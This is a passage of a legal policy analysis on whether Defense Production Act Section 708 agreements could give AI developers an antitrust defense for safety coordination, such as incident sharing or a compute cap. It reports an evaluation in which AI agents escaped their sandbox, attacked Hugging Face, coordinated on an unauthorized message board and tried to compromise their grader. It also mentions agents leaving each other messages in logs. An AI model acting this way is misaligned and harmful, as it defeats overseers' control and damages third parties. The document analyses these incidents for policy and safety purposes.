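The Justice Department's December and April notices on the agreement contain a small mistake. Officials must apply the necessity test separately to an agreement and to its plans of action, but both notices quote the finding in the words meant for plans. The summary at the top of each notice uses the right words, and a court would probably treat the error as a slip. But participants would have to show these notices to a judge, and they could ask the department to correct them before anyone sues.

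Participants also should not rely on descriptions of the consortium written for investors. Advisor Perspectives says that the program has "secured direct antitrust immunity" from the Justice Department. The department's own announcement, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*, describes a "limited antitrust defense" and says the department will continue monitoring. A company that believed it had immunity might well be less careful than the limited defense requires.

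#### Results so far

The consortium has produced plans, but no increase in fuel supply can clearly be credited to it. On April 23, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a campaign called "Nuclear Dominance — 3 by 33." The consortium wants a secure and competitive domestic fuel supply and faster deployment of advanced reactors by 2033. It also aims to explore how the Defense Production Act could help with workforce, finance and innovation. The announcement sets no target for how much fuel the country should produce by 2033.

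The Northern Miner's *US plans ‘sprints’ in uranium output, reactor builds* reports that work was to begin with a series of 60-day "sprints" and that the department did not disclose what they would involve. If the first sprint started immediately, it ended in late June, before the approved agreement appeared in the Federal Register.

Companies are adding enrichment capacity, but mostly for reasons other than the consortium. Power Magazine reports that in January 2026 the government awarded $900 million each to Centrus, General Matter and Orano Federal Services under a contracting program launched in 2024. The owner of the New Mexico plant is also adding centrifuges under an expansion that began in 2025. The consortium has not failed, since a uranium plant could not reasonably be expected within months of an agreement. But it will be hard to tell later how much the consortium contributed,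 because subsidies and the Russian import ban also encourage companies to expand.

An AI agreement would face a worse version of the same problem. Officials can count the uranium that American plants enrich, but if developers followed a compute cap for a year and no disaster occurred, nobody could be sure that the cap had prevented one.

### The munitions determination

Presidential Determination 2026-15, dated June 11, 2026, concerns the supply of missiles and other munitions. In it, Trump found that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" (quoted in Mondaq) may threaten the national defense, and he gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth the power to set up voluntary agreements.

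The war with Iran made the subject urgent. An April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that American forces may have used more than half of their stock of four critical munitions, including Tomahawk missiles, according to CBS News. Hegseth testified in April that replacing what the military had used could take "months to years," but in June he denied that the stockpile was in crisis and called it "great."

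The Secretary of War's denial that there was an emergency does not undermine the President's finding, because Section 708 requires only a possible threat. But it could hurt a munitions maker that broke a commercial contract to follow an agreement. The defense to contract claims applies only during an emergency, and the customer's lawyer would surely quote the denial. An AI sponsor should also avoid contradicting itself by telling Congress that AI agents pose a grave threat while telling investors that the risks are under control.

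#### What the companies would discuss

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of the effort, wants companies from across the munitions supply chain to share information on workforce, engineering, materials and electronics, according to Edwards (2026), *Michael Cadenazzi*. They would also discuss how the Pentagon certifies and qualifies parts. He hopes to increase capacity in areas including solid rocket motors.

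Suppose three missile makers depend on one supplier of a chemical for rocket motors. Each knows its own orders but not the others', so together they may order more than the supplier can make. Under an agreement, the companies could give their figures to the Pentagon, which could work out the total need and help the supplier expand. Without an agreement, they would have to be careful about sharing these figures, which might reveal how many missiles each company plans to offer and at what cost.

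Cadenazzi's claim that such conversations "can't happen across companies" unless the Pentagon provides the framework is a little too strong. Rivals may lawfully discuss many technical subjects, and the Pentagon can talk to each supplier separately. But a company's lawyers may well forbid a meeting that would probably be legal, and an approved agreement would make it much easier for them to allow it.

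#### Where the agreement stands

The nine months of preparation that Cadenazzi described, and that Defense Daily also reports, led only to the determination, not to an agreement.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has gone since the determination. Mondaq's primer, written afterward, mentions no draft or approved munitions agreement. Until an agreement takes effect, missile makers have an antitrust defense at most for drafting talks that the Pentagon has properly started.

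The delay is notable because munitions should be an easy case. Nobody doubts that missiles serve the national defense, the sponsor is also the customer, and a war had just depleted the country's stock. The sponsor of an AI safety agreement would probably need longer just to settle the agreement's purpose.

### Whether any agreement has limited output

None of the agreements described here was meant to reduce an industry's output. The oil companies replaced lost supplies and moved their oil to where it was needed. The nuclear agreement is meant to increase the supply of fuel, and the munitions determination is meant to increase the supply of missiles. Less is documented about the thirty agreements from the Act's first year, but the ones Toto and colleagues name were among companies arming the country for a war.

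Several of these agreements did leave some people with less. Oil shipped from Texas to France was not available to buyers in New Jersey, and American buyers paid more for oil in 1957. By replacing Iranian oil, the companies in the petroleum agreement also made it much easier to keep up a boycott of Iran's nationalized industry, whose exports almost stopped. The boycott was separate from the agreement, which increased the supply from everywhere else, though someone looking for a precedent for restraint could cite this case.

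The limits on oil output during the Suez emergency came from a state agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, which set monthly ceilings on what wells in Texas could produce. It was slow to raise them that winter, even though Europe was short of fuel. State law required oil companies to obey the ceilings, so they did not need an antitrust defense for doing so.

During the Korean War, the government also preferred orders to voluntary agreements when it wanted to reduce production. To save steel, copper and aluminum for weapons, it limited how much of these metals manufacturers could use in civilian goods, so carmakers did not need an agreement with each other to build fewer cars. Judging by this history, officials have used voluntary agreements to increase an industry's output and compulsion to limit it.

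#### Restraint as a side effect

An agreement meant to expand supply can still reduce it somewhere. Suppose two companies each plan to build a plant that converts uranium for enrichment, and the consortium's figures show that utilities will need only one. If one company drops its project after seeing them, the industry ends up with less conversion capacity than competition would have produced. Officials might consider this sensible planning, but it raises an antitrust concern because the remaining plant has no new rival.

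Nobody has reported such a case in the nuclear consortium, but the consortium still shows that expanding an industry and restraining it are harder to separate than the stated purposes suggest. If the Justice Department can approve joint planning that carries this risk, it cannot consistently treat every loss of output as sufficient reason to reject an agreement.

A compute cap would go much further, because its purpose would be restraint, and it would apparently be the first agreement of that kind under Section 708. Being the first would not make it unlawful, but the Attorney General would have no earlier finding to copy, and the participants could not tell a court that the government had always read the law this way.

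Developers might do better with an agreement that reallocates computing power. Each could promise, for example, to use a fifth of its research computing for safety tests and defenses against escaped agents. Work on more capable models would slow somewhat, but the companies would be moving a resource to where the government needed it, much as oil companies moved tankers. If the share rose to nine-tenths, opponents would rightly say that the agreement was in effect a compute cap.

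### Whether the agreements favor incumbents

Established companies usually know more about an industry than officials do, so a sponsor is likely to rely on them. These companies can then help decide what counts as a shortage and who is fit to relieve it. The plan may be based on the old production method even if a newcomer has a cheaper one.

Complaints of this kind date back to the first oil agreements. The emergency committees of the 1950s were made up of large companies with foreign operations and did not include the many small producers in Texas and Oklahoma. When Europe needed American oil in the winter of 1956–57, small producers far from the coast complained that they lacked the pipelines to reach the export trade. They did benefit from the higher crude price, though, so the large companies were not the only ones to gain from the emergency.

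Few critics seem to have examined whether the nuclear and munitions efforts favor incumbents. Grabow's objection that the Act lets the federal government subsidize favored industries is broader, and it applies more to the enrichment awards than to a consortium that gives out no money. The worry about incumbents is still easy to apply to the nuclear consortium, because its members hear early what officials want and meet possible customers under government sponsorship, while outsiders have to rely on the Federal Register.

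The government mainly defends these agreements by saying that they are open to newcomers. Section 708 requires participants to be reasonably representative of the industry, and the Energy Department told companies that it was "carefully reviewing each expression of interest." Reactor developers that have not yet built a commercial plant, such as Oklo, signed alongside the big utilities. For munitions, Cadenazzi has stressed collaboration between traditional contractors, newer defense technology companies and commercial manufacturers. The Justice Department points to supervision, saying it will lead the monitoring of the nuclear consortium, together with the FTC and the Energy Department.

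Open membership is a good answer to the charge that the agreement excludes firms, but a weaker answer to the charge that some members have more influence than others. A utility with thousands of employees can easily send someone to three-quarters of the meetings, while a start-up with twenty may have to take its chief engineer away from designing the reactor. The department also decides whom to admit, so a newcomer depends on the judgment of officials who work with its larger rivals every week.

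The effect of an AI agreement on newcomers would depend on what it required. A compute cap set at the level the leaders had already reached would restrain only the leaders, and a smaller developer could use the year to catch up. Requiring expensive safety tests would make it harder for smaller developers to catch up, especially if customers or insurers began to expect the same tests from everyone. The Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging," according to Law360, while it was sponsoring the nuclear consortium. It could defend both positions on the grounds that the consortium has more than 90 companies and aims to build things. A cap agreed by four developers would lack both defenses, so its sponsor would need to show that smaller companies had a real say in the level of the cap.

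## Whether AI safety coordination counts as national defense

The sponsor of an AI safety agreement would have to explain its connection to the national defense, which was obvious for uranium and missiles. The sponsor would need to support a presidential finding of a possible direct threat, and then show that the agreement would help provide for the national defense. AI probably meets the first requirement already. The second is easy to meet for an agreement to exchange warnings and much harder for an agreement to slow AI development.

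### Threats that could support a finding

The Act defines "national defense" as a list of programs and activities rather than as safety in general, so a finding about AI should name something on the list that AI might damage. The obvious choice is critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based," so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health. The power grid meets that definition, but most companies' websites do not.

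AI safety coordination counts as national defense most easily when it aims to prevent cyberattacks carried out with AI. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos could complete the attack with some reliability. If criminals or foreign intelligence services had such a model, they could use it against a water utility as easily as against a retailer.

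The government already treats protection against cyberattacks as a use of the Act. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites guidance from the committee that coordinates agencies' use of Title I. Under that guidance, the President can set priorities and allocate resources to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Title I and Section 708 use the same definition of national defense, so a sponsor could apply the same reasoning to an AI safety agreement.

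Biological weapons fit the definition about as well, because it includes homeland security, which the Act defines as efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, make the country less vulnerable to them and recover from them. An agreement to stop models from helping a terrorist produce a pathogen would be such an effort. FEMA's pandemic agreement shows that officials have treated disease as a national defense problem. But there is less public evidence of the danger. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes growing model capabilities that people could misuse to develop biological weapons, and predicts that biology will soon have a shock like the one Mythos caused in cybersecurity. A prediction can support a finding of a possible threat, but a sponsor would rather cite an incident.

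### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI systems exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment where they were supposed to work, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The firm calls this the first verifiable case of a major AI developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

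A President could reasonably infer that agents that broke into one company during a test might break into a hospital or a utility for some equally incidental reason. About 95 percent of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI was still using only internally, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule requiring developers to test models before releasing them would therefore not have been enough.

The incident is weaker evidence of a direct threat to the national defense. Hugging Face is important to people who build AI, but the power grid does not depend on it. The agents were also working on hacking tasks when they escaped. A skeptic could say that one company ran a dangerous test in an insecure sandbox and should fix the sandbox.

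These objections are fair, but they don't rule out a finding, because the threat only has to be possible. The munitions finding did not depend on the country having already lost a battle for lack of missiles. An AI finding could similarly cite what the agents did in July and explain what more capable agents might do to critical infrastructure. It should not rely on homeland security alone, because that part of the definition is about terrorism, which does not clearly include software acting on its own.

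The disaster-relief part of the definition offers some further support. Title VI of the Stafford Act covers preparation for hazards, including any disaster that results from an "accidental or man-caused event," which could describe a swarm of escaped agents. But the Defense Production Act's definition includes only preparedness activities conducted under Title VI, which FEMA administers, so this argument would be stronger if the sponsor were FEMA rather than the Commerce Department.

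### How closely a court would look

A court would probably defer to the President's view of the facts. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion. Judges defer less on what a statute's words mean. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text. He notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

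Subscribers suing over a compute cap would therefore do better to argue that slowing AI is not "national defense" than that the President exaggerated the danger. The major questions doctrine might help them, but less than it helped the opponents of the tariffs, because importers had to pay the tariffs, while developers can choose whether to join a voluntary agreement. The subscribers' best reply would be that they themselves never agreed to the cap.

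The government's own conduct would make it awkward for officials to deny that frontier AI concerns the national defense. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, 2026, and that the controls also cut off the public's access. Just Security reports that they lasted 18 days. In February, the Pentagon had threatened to use Title I against Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that such an order is premised on the technology being essential to national defense.

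None of this proves that a particular agreement would reduce the danger. For example, a fire may threaten a munitions plant, but an agreement among the plant's suppliers to close for a year would not obviously help provide for the national defense.

### The wording that Congress removed in 2009

Congress loosened the purpose test in 2009. Since 1975, an agreement had to contribute to the country's defense through preparedness programs "and the expansion of productive capacity and supply" beyond essential civilian needs. Congress replaced this language with "national defense", as the notes to the U.S. Code show.

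A compute cap would almost certainly have failed the old test because it doesn't expand anyone's capacity. An agreement to share warnings might also have failed. It could count as a preparedness program, but the old wording joined preparedness to expansion with an "and," so a strict judge could have required both. Subsection (c)(1), on its face, no longer requires either agreement to expand anything.

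#### The case that restraint now qualifies

Supporters of a cap would first point to the deletion. Courts usually assume Congress means to change the law when it changes the words, and it is hard to see what the deletion achieved if every agreement must still increase supply. The Justice Department now describes Section 708 as authorizing agreements "necessary to meet national defense requirements," a description that doesn't mention production.

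They could also point out that protecting something often means doing less. Suppose electricity companies discovered a flaw in a control device they all used, and agreed under Section 708 to disconnect it until the manufacturer repaired it. The companies would generate no more electricity than before, and might generate slightly less, but they would clearly be protecting critical infrastructure, which the Act lists as part of national defense. A cap on training is similar, if one accepts that the next model poses a comparable risk to the faulty device.

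Banking offers a precedent for deliberate restraint that the industrial agreements do not. In 1951 the Federal Reserve set up a voluntary credit restraint program under Section 708, and banks, insurers and other lenders agreed to turn down loans that would add to inflation without helping defense or essential production. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress prohibited new agreements of this kind after June 30, 1952, and removed the prohibition in 1969. Congress would have had no reason to ban credit agreements if Section 708 had never allowed them. A compute cap would therefore be somewhat less novel than the history of oil and munitions agreements suggests.

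The credit program is not a close match, however. In 1951 the Act had a title on restricting credit, so the lenders were pursuing one of its stated aims. Slowing AI has never been one of those aims. The lenders were also trying to restrain prices and leave more money for weapons and factories. A compute cap, by contrast, would leave the unused computing power with the developers, who could use it for anything the agreement permitted.

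#### The case that it doesn't

Opponents would reply that the deletion should be read together with the rest of the Act. The official heading of Section 708 still refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply." Section 2, the Act's statement of policy, is mainly about whether American industry can supply what the country needs. The agreements now under way follow that policy. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026), Michael Cadenazzi describes the munitions effort as a way for suppliers to "essentially collude," and its purpose is to make more weapons.

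Congress also seems unlikely to have been thinking about restraint in 2009. The same amendment added the faster route for events that degrade or destroy critical infrastructure, which suggests that Congress wanted agreements to be available after hurricanes and attacks, when the usual problem is a shortage. Opponents would say that if Congress had meant to let rivals agree to make less, it would have stated such a large change more clearly. They could add that courts tend to read exceptions to antitrust law narrowly.

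Supporters have the stronger textual argument. A heading can help a judge interpret an unclear provision, but it can't restore a requirement that Congress removed. A general term can also cover uses that Congress didn't foresee, and "national defense" is very general. The opponents' arguments are still good enough to persuade some judges, and the developers would face treble damages if one of those judges heard their case. A sponsor should therefore tie the agreement to named infrastructure, a named threat and a test for when the restraint ends, rather than defend restraint for its own sake.

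### The dispute over Executive Order 14110

The government has applied the Act to AI safety once, though not through Section 708. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to report how they trained these models, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave.

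Bullock and colleagues trace these reporting duties to section 705 of the Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The reports began by late January 2024, when *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the plan. By that summer, the Commerce Department had published almost no details about the requirements.

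Critics, including Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups, said that the order stretched the statute. Utah and 19 other states raised objections in comments to the government. One argument was that AI did not present a national emergency, and another was that the Act is about production, "not restriction."

Bullock and colleagues find both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency. They think the information must, at most, be relevant to the national defense, and the government had already listed "safe and/or secure AI" among the technologies that matter to national security. On production, they argue that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding plastic. They also cite a 2018 section 705 survey of companies that supply the C-17 military aircraft, which included more than ten pages on physical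 and cyber security.

They concede that the order was unusual. Agencies had mostly used section 705 to survey an industry at a particular moment, while the order required reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to collecting such data in peacetime because it would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

No court settled the dispute. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Rozenshtein thinks the order still makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. That seems right, but a rescinded order that no judge reviewed is weak authority, particularly for an administration whose party called it overreach.

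Critics called the order overreach mainly because it also compelled companies to report. Ball and Frazier argue that using Title VII to govern frontier models runs counter to the marginal role Congress intended for it. They object to a proposal to make developers submit models for government vetting, and they mention that Title VII does allow voluntary agreements among companies. Much of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to a voluntary agreement under Section 708.

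It doesn't avoid the argument about restriction, which is stronger against a compute cap than it was against the order, because the order made companies report on their training runs but didn't stop any of them. The reply about manufacturing also covers only some of the agreements developers might want. A factory that inspects its products is still producing them, so the reply works for an agreement on common safety tests. It doesn't work for a compute cap, which is like a factory agreeing with its rivals not to build a larger product.

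### Illustration: an agreement to share incidents

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security sponsors an agreement under which developers warn one another about escaped agents and unrepaired flaws. The department is a natural sponsor because it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and local governments protect their networks.

Under subsection (c)(1), the President would find that AI agents capable of exploiting software without instructions may pose a direct threat to critical infrastructure. The agreement's purpose would be to find and repair the flaws before agents or attackers can use them. The Act's definition of national defense explicitly includes critical infrastructure protection, so this agreement should easily pass the purpose test. It would depend little on the 2009 amendment, because a repaired system can supply more than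 a broken one.

**Members, subsection (h)(10).** The developers already have an information-sharing body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it. A sponsor that adopted the Forum's membership might not have a representative group. The sponsor should invite the Forum's AI developers, SpaceXAI, several smaller companies, and businesses that host models or rent out computing power. Hugging Face would have an obvious interest in joining.

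*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) lists incidents and near misses among the things developers could usefully share. A plan of action under subsection (b)(2) could require a member to tell CISA within a day when an agent leaves its sandbox, attacks a system that nobody assigned to it, or gets around a safeguard that others also use. CISA would remove names and commercial details before warning the other members. If engineers needed to talk directly, a federal employee would join the call, and the plan would forbid any discussion of prices, release dates or future training runs.

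Suppose a developer sees its agents leaving messages for each other in a shared log file. The behavior does no harm, and the developer would rather not publish it. Under the plan, it would report the behavior to CISA, and a rival preparing a much larger test could check its own logs before starting. Nobody can know whether such a warning would have prevented the July attack, but sharing it wouldn't reduce anyone's output.

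A separate plan could deal with distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Just Security reports that Chinese developers have distilled American models on an industrial scale, gaining access by deception. Members could share the network origins, account details and patterns of behavior that identify such users. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, has testified that antitrust concerns have kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

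This plan would need more supervision than the plan for incidents. Members who only share warning signs can each decide whom to block, but if they agree to block the same accounts, a customer who loses access everywhere could allege a group boycott (an agreement among rivals to refuse to deal with somebody). The sponsor should approve the criteria for blocking, and the plan should give wrongly blocked customers a way to complain.

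The weakest legal point is the necessity finding, which would be harder to obtain than the presidential finding because developers can already share much of this information lawfully. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If those protections lapse, the case that developers need Section 708 would become much stronger.

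### Illustration: an agreement to cap training compute

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the Secretary of Commerce sponsors a one-year pacing agreement. Under it, no member may start a training run above a fixed amount of computing power until its most capable existing model has passed agreed safety tests. A developer whose model passes may go ahead immediately, even if its rivals' models have failed.

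**Sponsor, subsection (c)(2).** The Commerce Department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, so it could examine the substance of a disputed test result, which the antitrust defense probably requires. But it has no permanent legal standing, and its previous director lasted four days. If CAISI lost its staff or its purpose halfway through the year, the members might lose the active supervision their defense depends on.

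**Threat, subsection (c)(1).** The President would have to connect training compute with the danger. He might find that more capable models can attack critical infrastructure, that developers cannot yet reliably control them, and that the danger begins before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack strongly supports the last point because most of the agents ran an internal model.

However, the attack also gives opponents a good argument. OpenAI had already trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a cap on the next training run would not have prevented the attack, but a better sandbox might have. The sponsor would need separate evidence that larger training runs produce models that existing safeguards can't contain. Without it, the sponsor would also find it harder to certify that the agreement is necessary.

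**Members, subsection (h)(10).** The core members would be Meta and the five companies that CAISI tests. The sponsor should also invite smaller developers, including those that let anyone download their models. A small developer might never come near the cap, but it could be subject to the tests later and would want to help choose them. Chinese developers would not be members, which matters a great deal to the purpose of the agreement.

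**Plan of action, subsection (b)(2).** A credible pause, as Anthropic put it in an essay quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The plan would therefore state:

- the cap, as a number of computing operations, with rules for counting any further training that a model receives after its main run;
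- the tests, such as whether a model tries to leave its sandbox or can attack a simulated utility without help;
- the people at CAISI who score the tests, and how long they have to do it;
- the date on which the cap ends, whatever the results.

Executive Order 14110 offers a template for the first item, since it used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models companies had to report. A new plan would need a much more carefully chosen threshold, because it would determine who could train models and not just who had to report them.

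Letting each developer proceed when its own model passes the tests would make the agreement easier to defend. Felstead worries about schemes in which one company's failed test suppresses another company's output. Under this rule, a failed test would delay only the company whose model failed. Members would also have a reason to compete at passing the tests, so the agreement would look more like a demanding product standard. But if the tests were so hard that no model passed, it would still be an agreement that nobody may build a better model.

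#### Whether a cap helps the national defense

The weakest legal point is that the sponsor would have to show that American developers help defend the country by training less while developers in China train as much as they can. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation has helped narrow the lead to four to six months. If no American model passed its tests and Chinese developers kept their pace, a one-year cap could eliminate that lead and leave American models behind. A customer's lawyer would surely ask how that helps provide for the national defense, and the Pentagon might too.

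The developers could answer that the lead would shrink more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. If Chinese companies improve partly by copying American models through distillation, they will improve less when there is nothing new to copy. The developers could also say that a more capable model doesn't help the military if its makers can't control it. Both answers are reasonable, but whether the cap makes the country safer depends on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, which nobody knows.

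A joint limit on release would be easier to defend than a joint limit on training. Just Security describes a strategy in which American companies first offer their most capable models only to trusted partners, so that Chinese developers have to wait longer to copy them. The companies would have to coordinate, because if one of them released a similar model widely, Chinese developers could copy that one instead. The agreement would withhold products from most customers, so it would raise the same antitrust problem as a limit on training. But its purpose would be to keep an American advantage, so the sponsor could cite competition with China as a reason for the agreement instead of having to answer it as an objection.

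The sponsor could not solve the problem just by calling the cap temporary. A short cap would give up less of the lead, but it would also give developers less time to make their models safe. The sponsor's best option is probably to let CAISI lift the cap early if a foreign developer comes close to catching up, and to define "close" in the plan. Even then, the Attorney General would have to agree that nothing less restrictive would work.

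### Who has proposed Section 708 for AI

The idea is older than Amodei's request. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI suggested that a voluntary agreement could cover information about dangerous capabilities, joint safety research and shared safety standards. They also mentioned agreements to pause, or to set a pace for increasing the size of training runs. They thought such agreements could together support a voluntary "pseudo-licensing regime" until Congress passed a law.

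The proposal takes up only about a paragraph of a long memo, in which Bullock and colleagues deliberately include authorities that the government is unlikely to use. They rate Title VII as reasonably likely to be used further for AI, but that rating covers the whole title, including the power to collect information. They do not work out which part of "national defense" an agreement would serve, or how its sponsor would justify a pause. Their reply to the critics of Executive Order 14110 is about section 705 and would need more work to support a limit on training runs.

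Most people who write about antitrust law and AI safety have considered sources of protection other than Section 708. Felstead's two articles discuss new legislation, agency guidance and formal letters from the Justice Department, but not Section 708. Just Security supports a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, which would protect companies that coordinate on AI security risks, including by delaying development or release.

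The bill could be useful to a sponsor even if it never passes, because a presidential finding could reuse much of its language. It lists six categories of risk, including offensive cyber weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Opponents of a cap could argue that Congress would not need to consider protecting coordinated delays if Section 708 already did so, but this argument is fairly weak because legislators often propose a clearer or faster version of something the law already allows.

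### Whether any agency has started

No agency appears to have begun an AI agreement under Section 708 as of December 2026, though the most direct evidence is from October. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* counts two uses of the section in Trump's second term, for munitions and nuclear fuel.

Neither of two existing arrangements appears to be a Section 708 agreement. CAISI's testing agreements are between the government and each developer separately, so they don't let rivals coordinate. The accord that Trump signed with the heads of leading AI companies on September 29 comes closer, because the companies made the same promises at the same time. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and create a board committee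 to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Nothing in AP's account suggests that a sponsor drafted it at public meetings or that the Attorney General made a necessity finding, so it probably doesn't give the companies an antitrust defense.

A sponsor would need the cooperation of officials who have shown little interest in special protection. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the remark about "moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. But both were responding to requests for an exemption, which would give them much less control than a supervised agreement under Section 708. Woodward said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting." Developers who want an agreement would also need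 to meet with the Commerce Department or Homeland Security, either of which could sponsor it.

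## The Attorney General's necessity test and the routes that need no immunity

Even if slowing AI counts as national defense, a voluntary agreement cannot take effect until the Attorney General finds that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" with less harm to competition or without any agreement. This may be the hardest condition in Section 708 for an AI agreement to meet, because most antitrust officials who have commented think developers can already cooperate on safety lawfully. If they are right, it is hard to see why a voluntary agreement would be necessary.

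### The officials who would decide

As head of the Antitrust Division, Stanley Woodward would make the finding. According to Mondaq, he alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity when he suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation. He would now have to explain why it does not leave enough. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, so someone other than Woodward could end up making the finding.

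Woodward would first have to consult FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who has been openly hostile to an exemption. Ferguson said at Georgetown University on September 15 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express. He thinks the regulations would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Ferguson cannot veto the finding. He also described his remarks as personal opinion and said that Trump would set AI policy, so he might go along with an agreement the President wanted.

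Two officials from the Biden administration also see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety doesn't require one "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws can address dangerous or defective AI products. Neither was defending a joint slowdown. Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products." An Attorney General who agreed with him could not make the necessity finding.

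A competitor harmed by the agreement could quote Woodward's own public remarks in court to argue that the Attorney General's finding was arbitrary. Judges cannot easily review the President's finding of a threat, but they can probably review the Attorney General's finding under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies.

In practice, though, the Justice Department has not treated every lawful alternative as a reason to find an agreement unnecessary. In April 2020, the Antitrust Division told medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to sue them for working with FEMA to get protective equipment to hospitals. Four months later, the Attorney General still found FEMA's voluntary agreement necessary, although companies could do some of the same work without it.

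The word "reasonably" helps to explain this, because lawful cooperation may still not happen if every company's lawyers advise against it. Lawfare argues that the perception of risk alone can deter cautious companies. A sponsor therefore has to show that developers won't cooperate enough without the agreement and that nothing less restrictive would change that, but it doesn't have to prove that safety cooperation is illegal. The strength of its case depends on what the developers want to agree on.

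### Sharing information about threats

Necessity is hardest to show for sharing technical warnings, because developers can already share many of them lawfully. By mid-September, OpenAI had been discussing safety coordination with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A skeptical Attorney General could cite those discussions as strong evidence that developers will talk without Section 708.

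A sponsor could reasonably reply that talks among three companies don't warn the rest of the industry, and that the companies may still avoid some subjects, as Frontier Model Forum director Chris Meserole says its members have done with distillation. The sponsor could build a narrow agreement around those subjects and document what the companies' lawyers would not let them discuss. That seems more promising than claiming that all sharing of safety information needs protection.

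### Common testing standards

Suppose developers want every company to test for the same dangerous capabilities in the same way, so that a "pass" means the same thing at each company. An independent standards body could write such standards, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could also publish a test that each developer adopted independently. The Attorney General would want to know why neither alternative was good enough.

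One answer is that a test does little if nothing happens when a model fails. A developer might promise not to release a failed model, but only if its rivals made the same promise, and CAISI's separate arrangements with each company don't include such an exchange. This gives the sponsor a real reason for an agreement, but it also makes the agreement more harmful to competition, because the companies would be deciding together which products customers may buy, as well as measuring them.

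Necessity is therefore doubtful for an agreement on how to test, but more plausible for one on how to respond to the results. A sponsor could limit the harm by making each developer responsible only for its own model, as in the compute cap described earlier.

### Pacing agreements

A pacing agreement is the easiest kind to defend on one half of the necessity test, because developers have a strong argument that they can't slow down together without one. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He also quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

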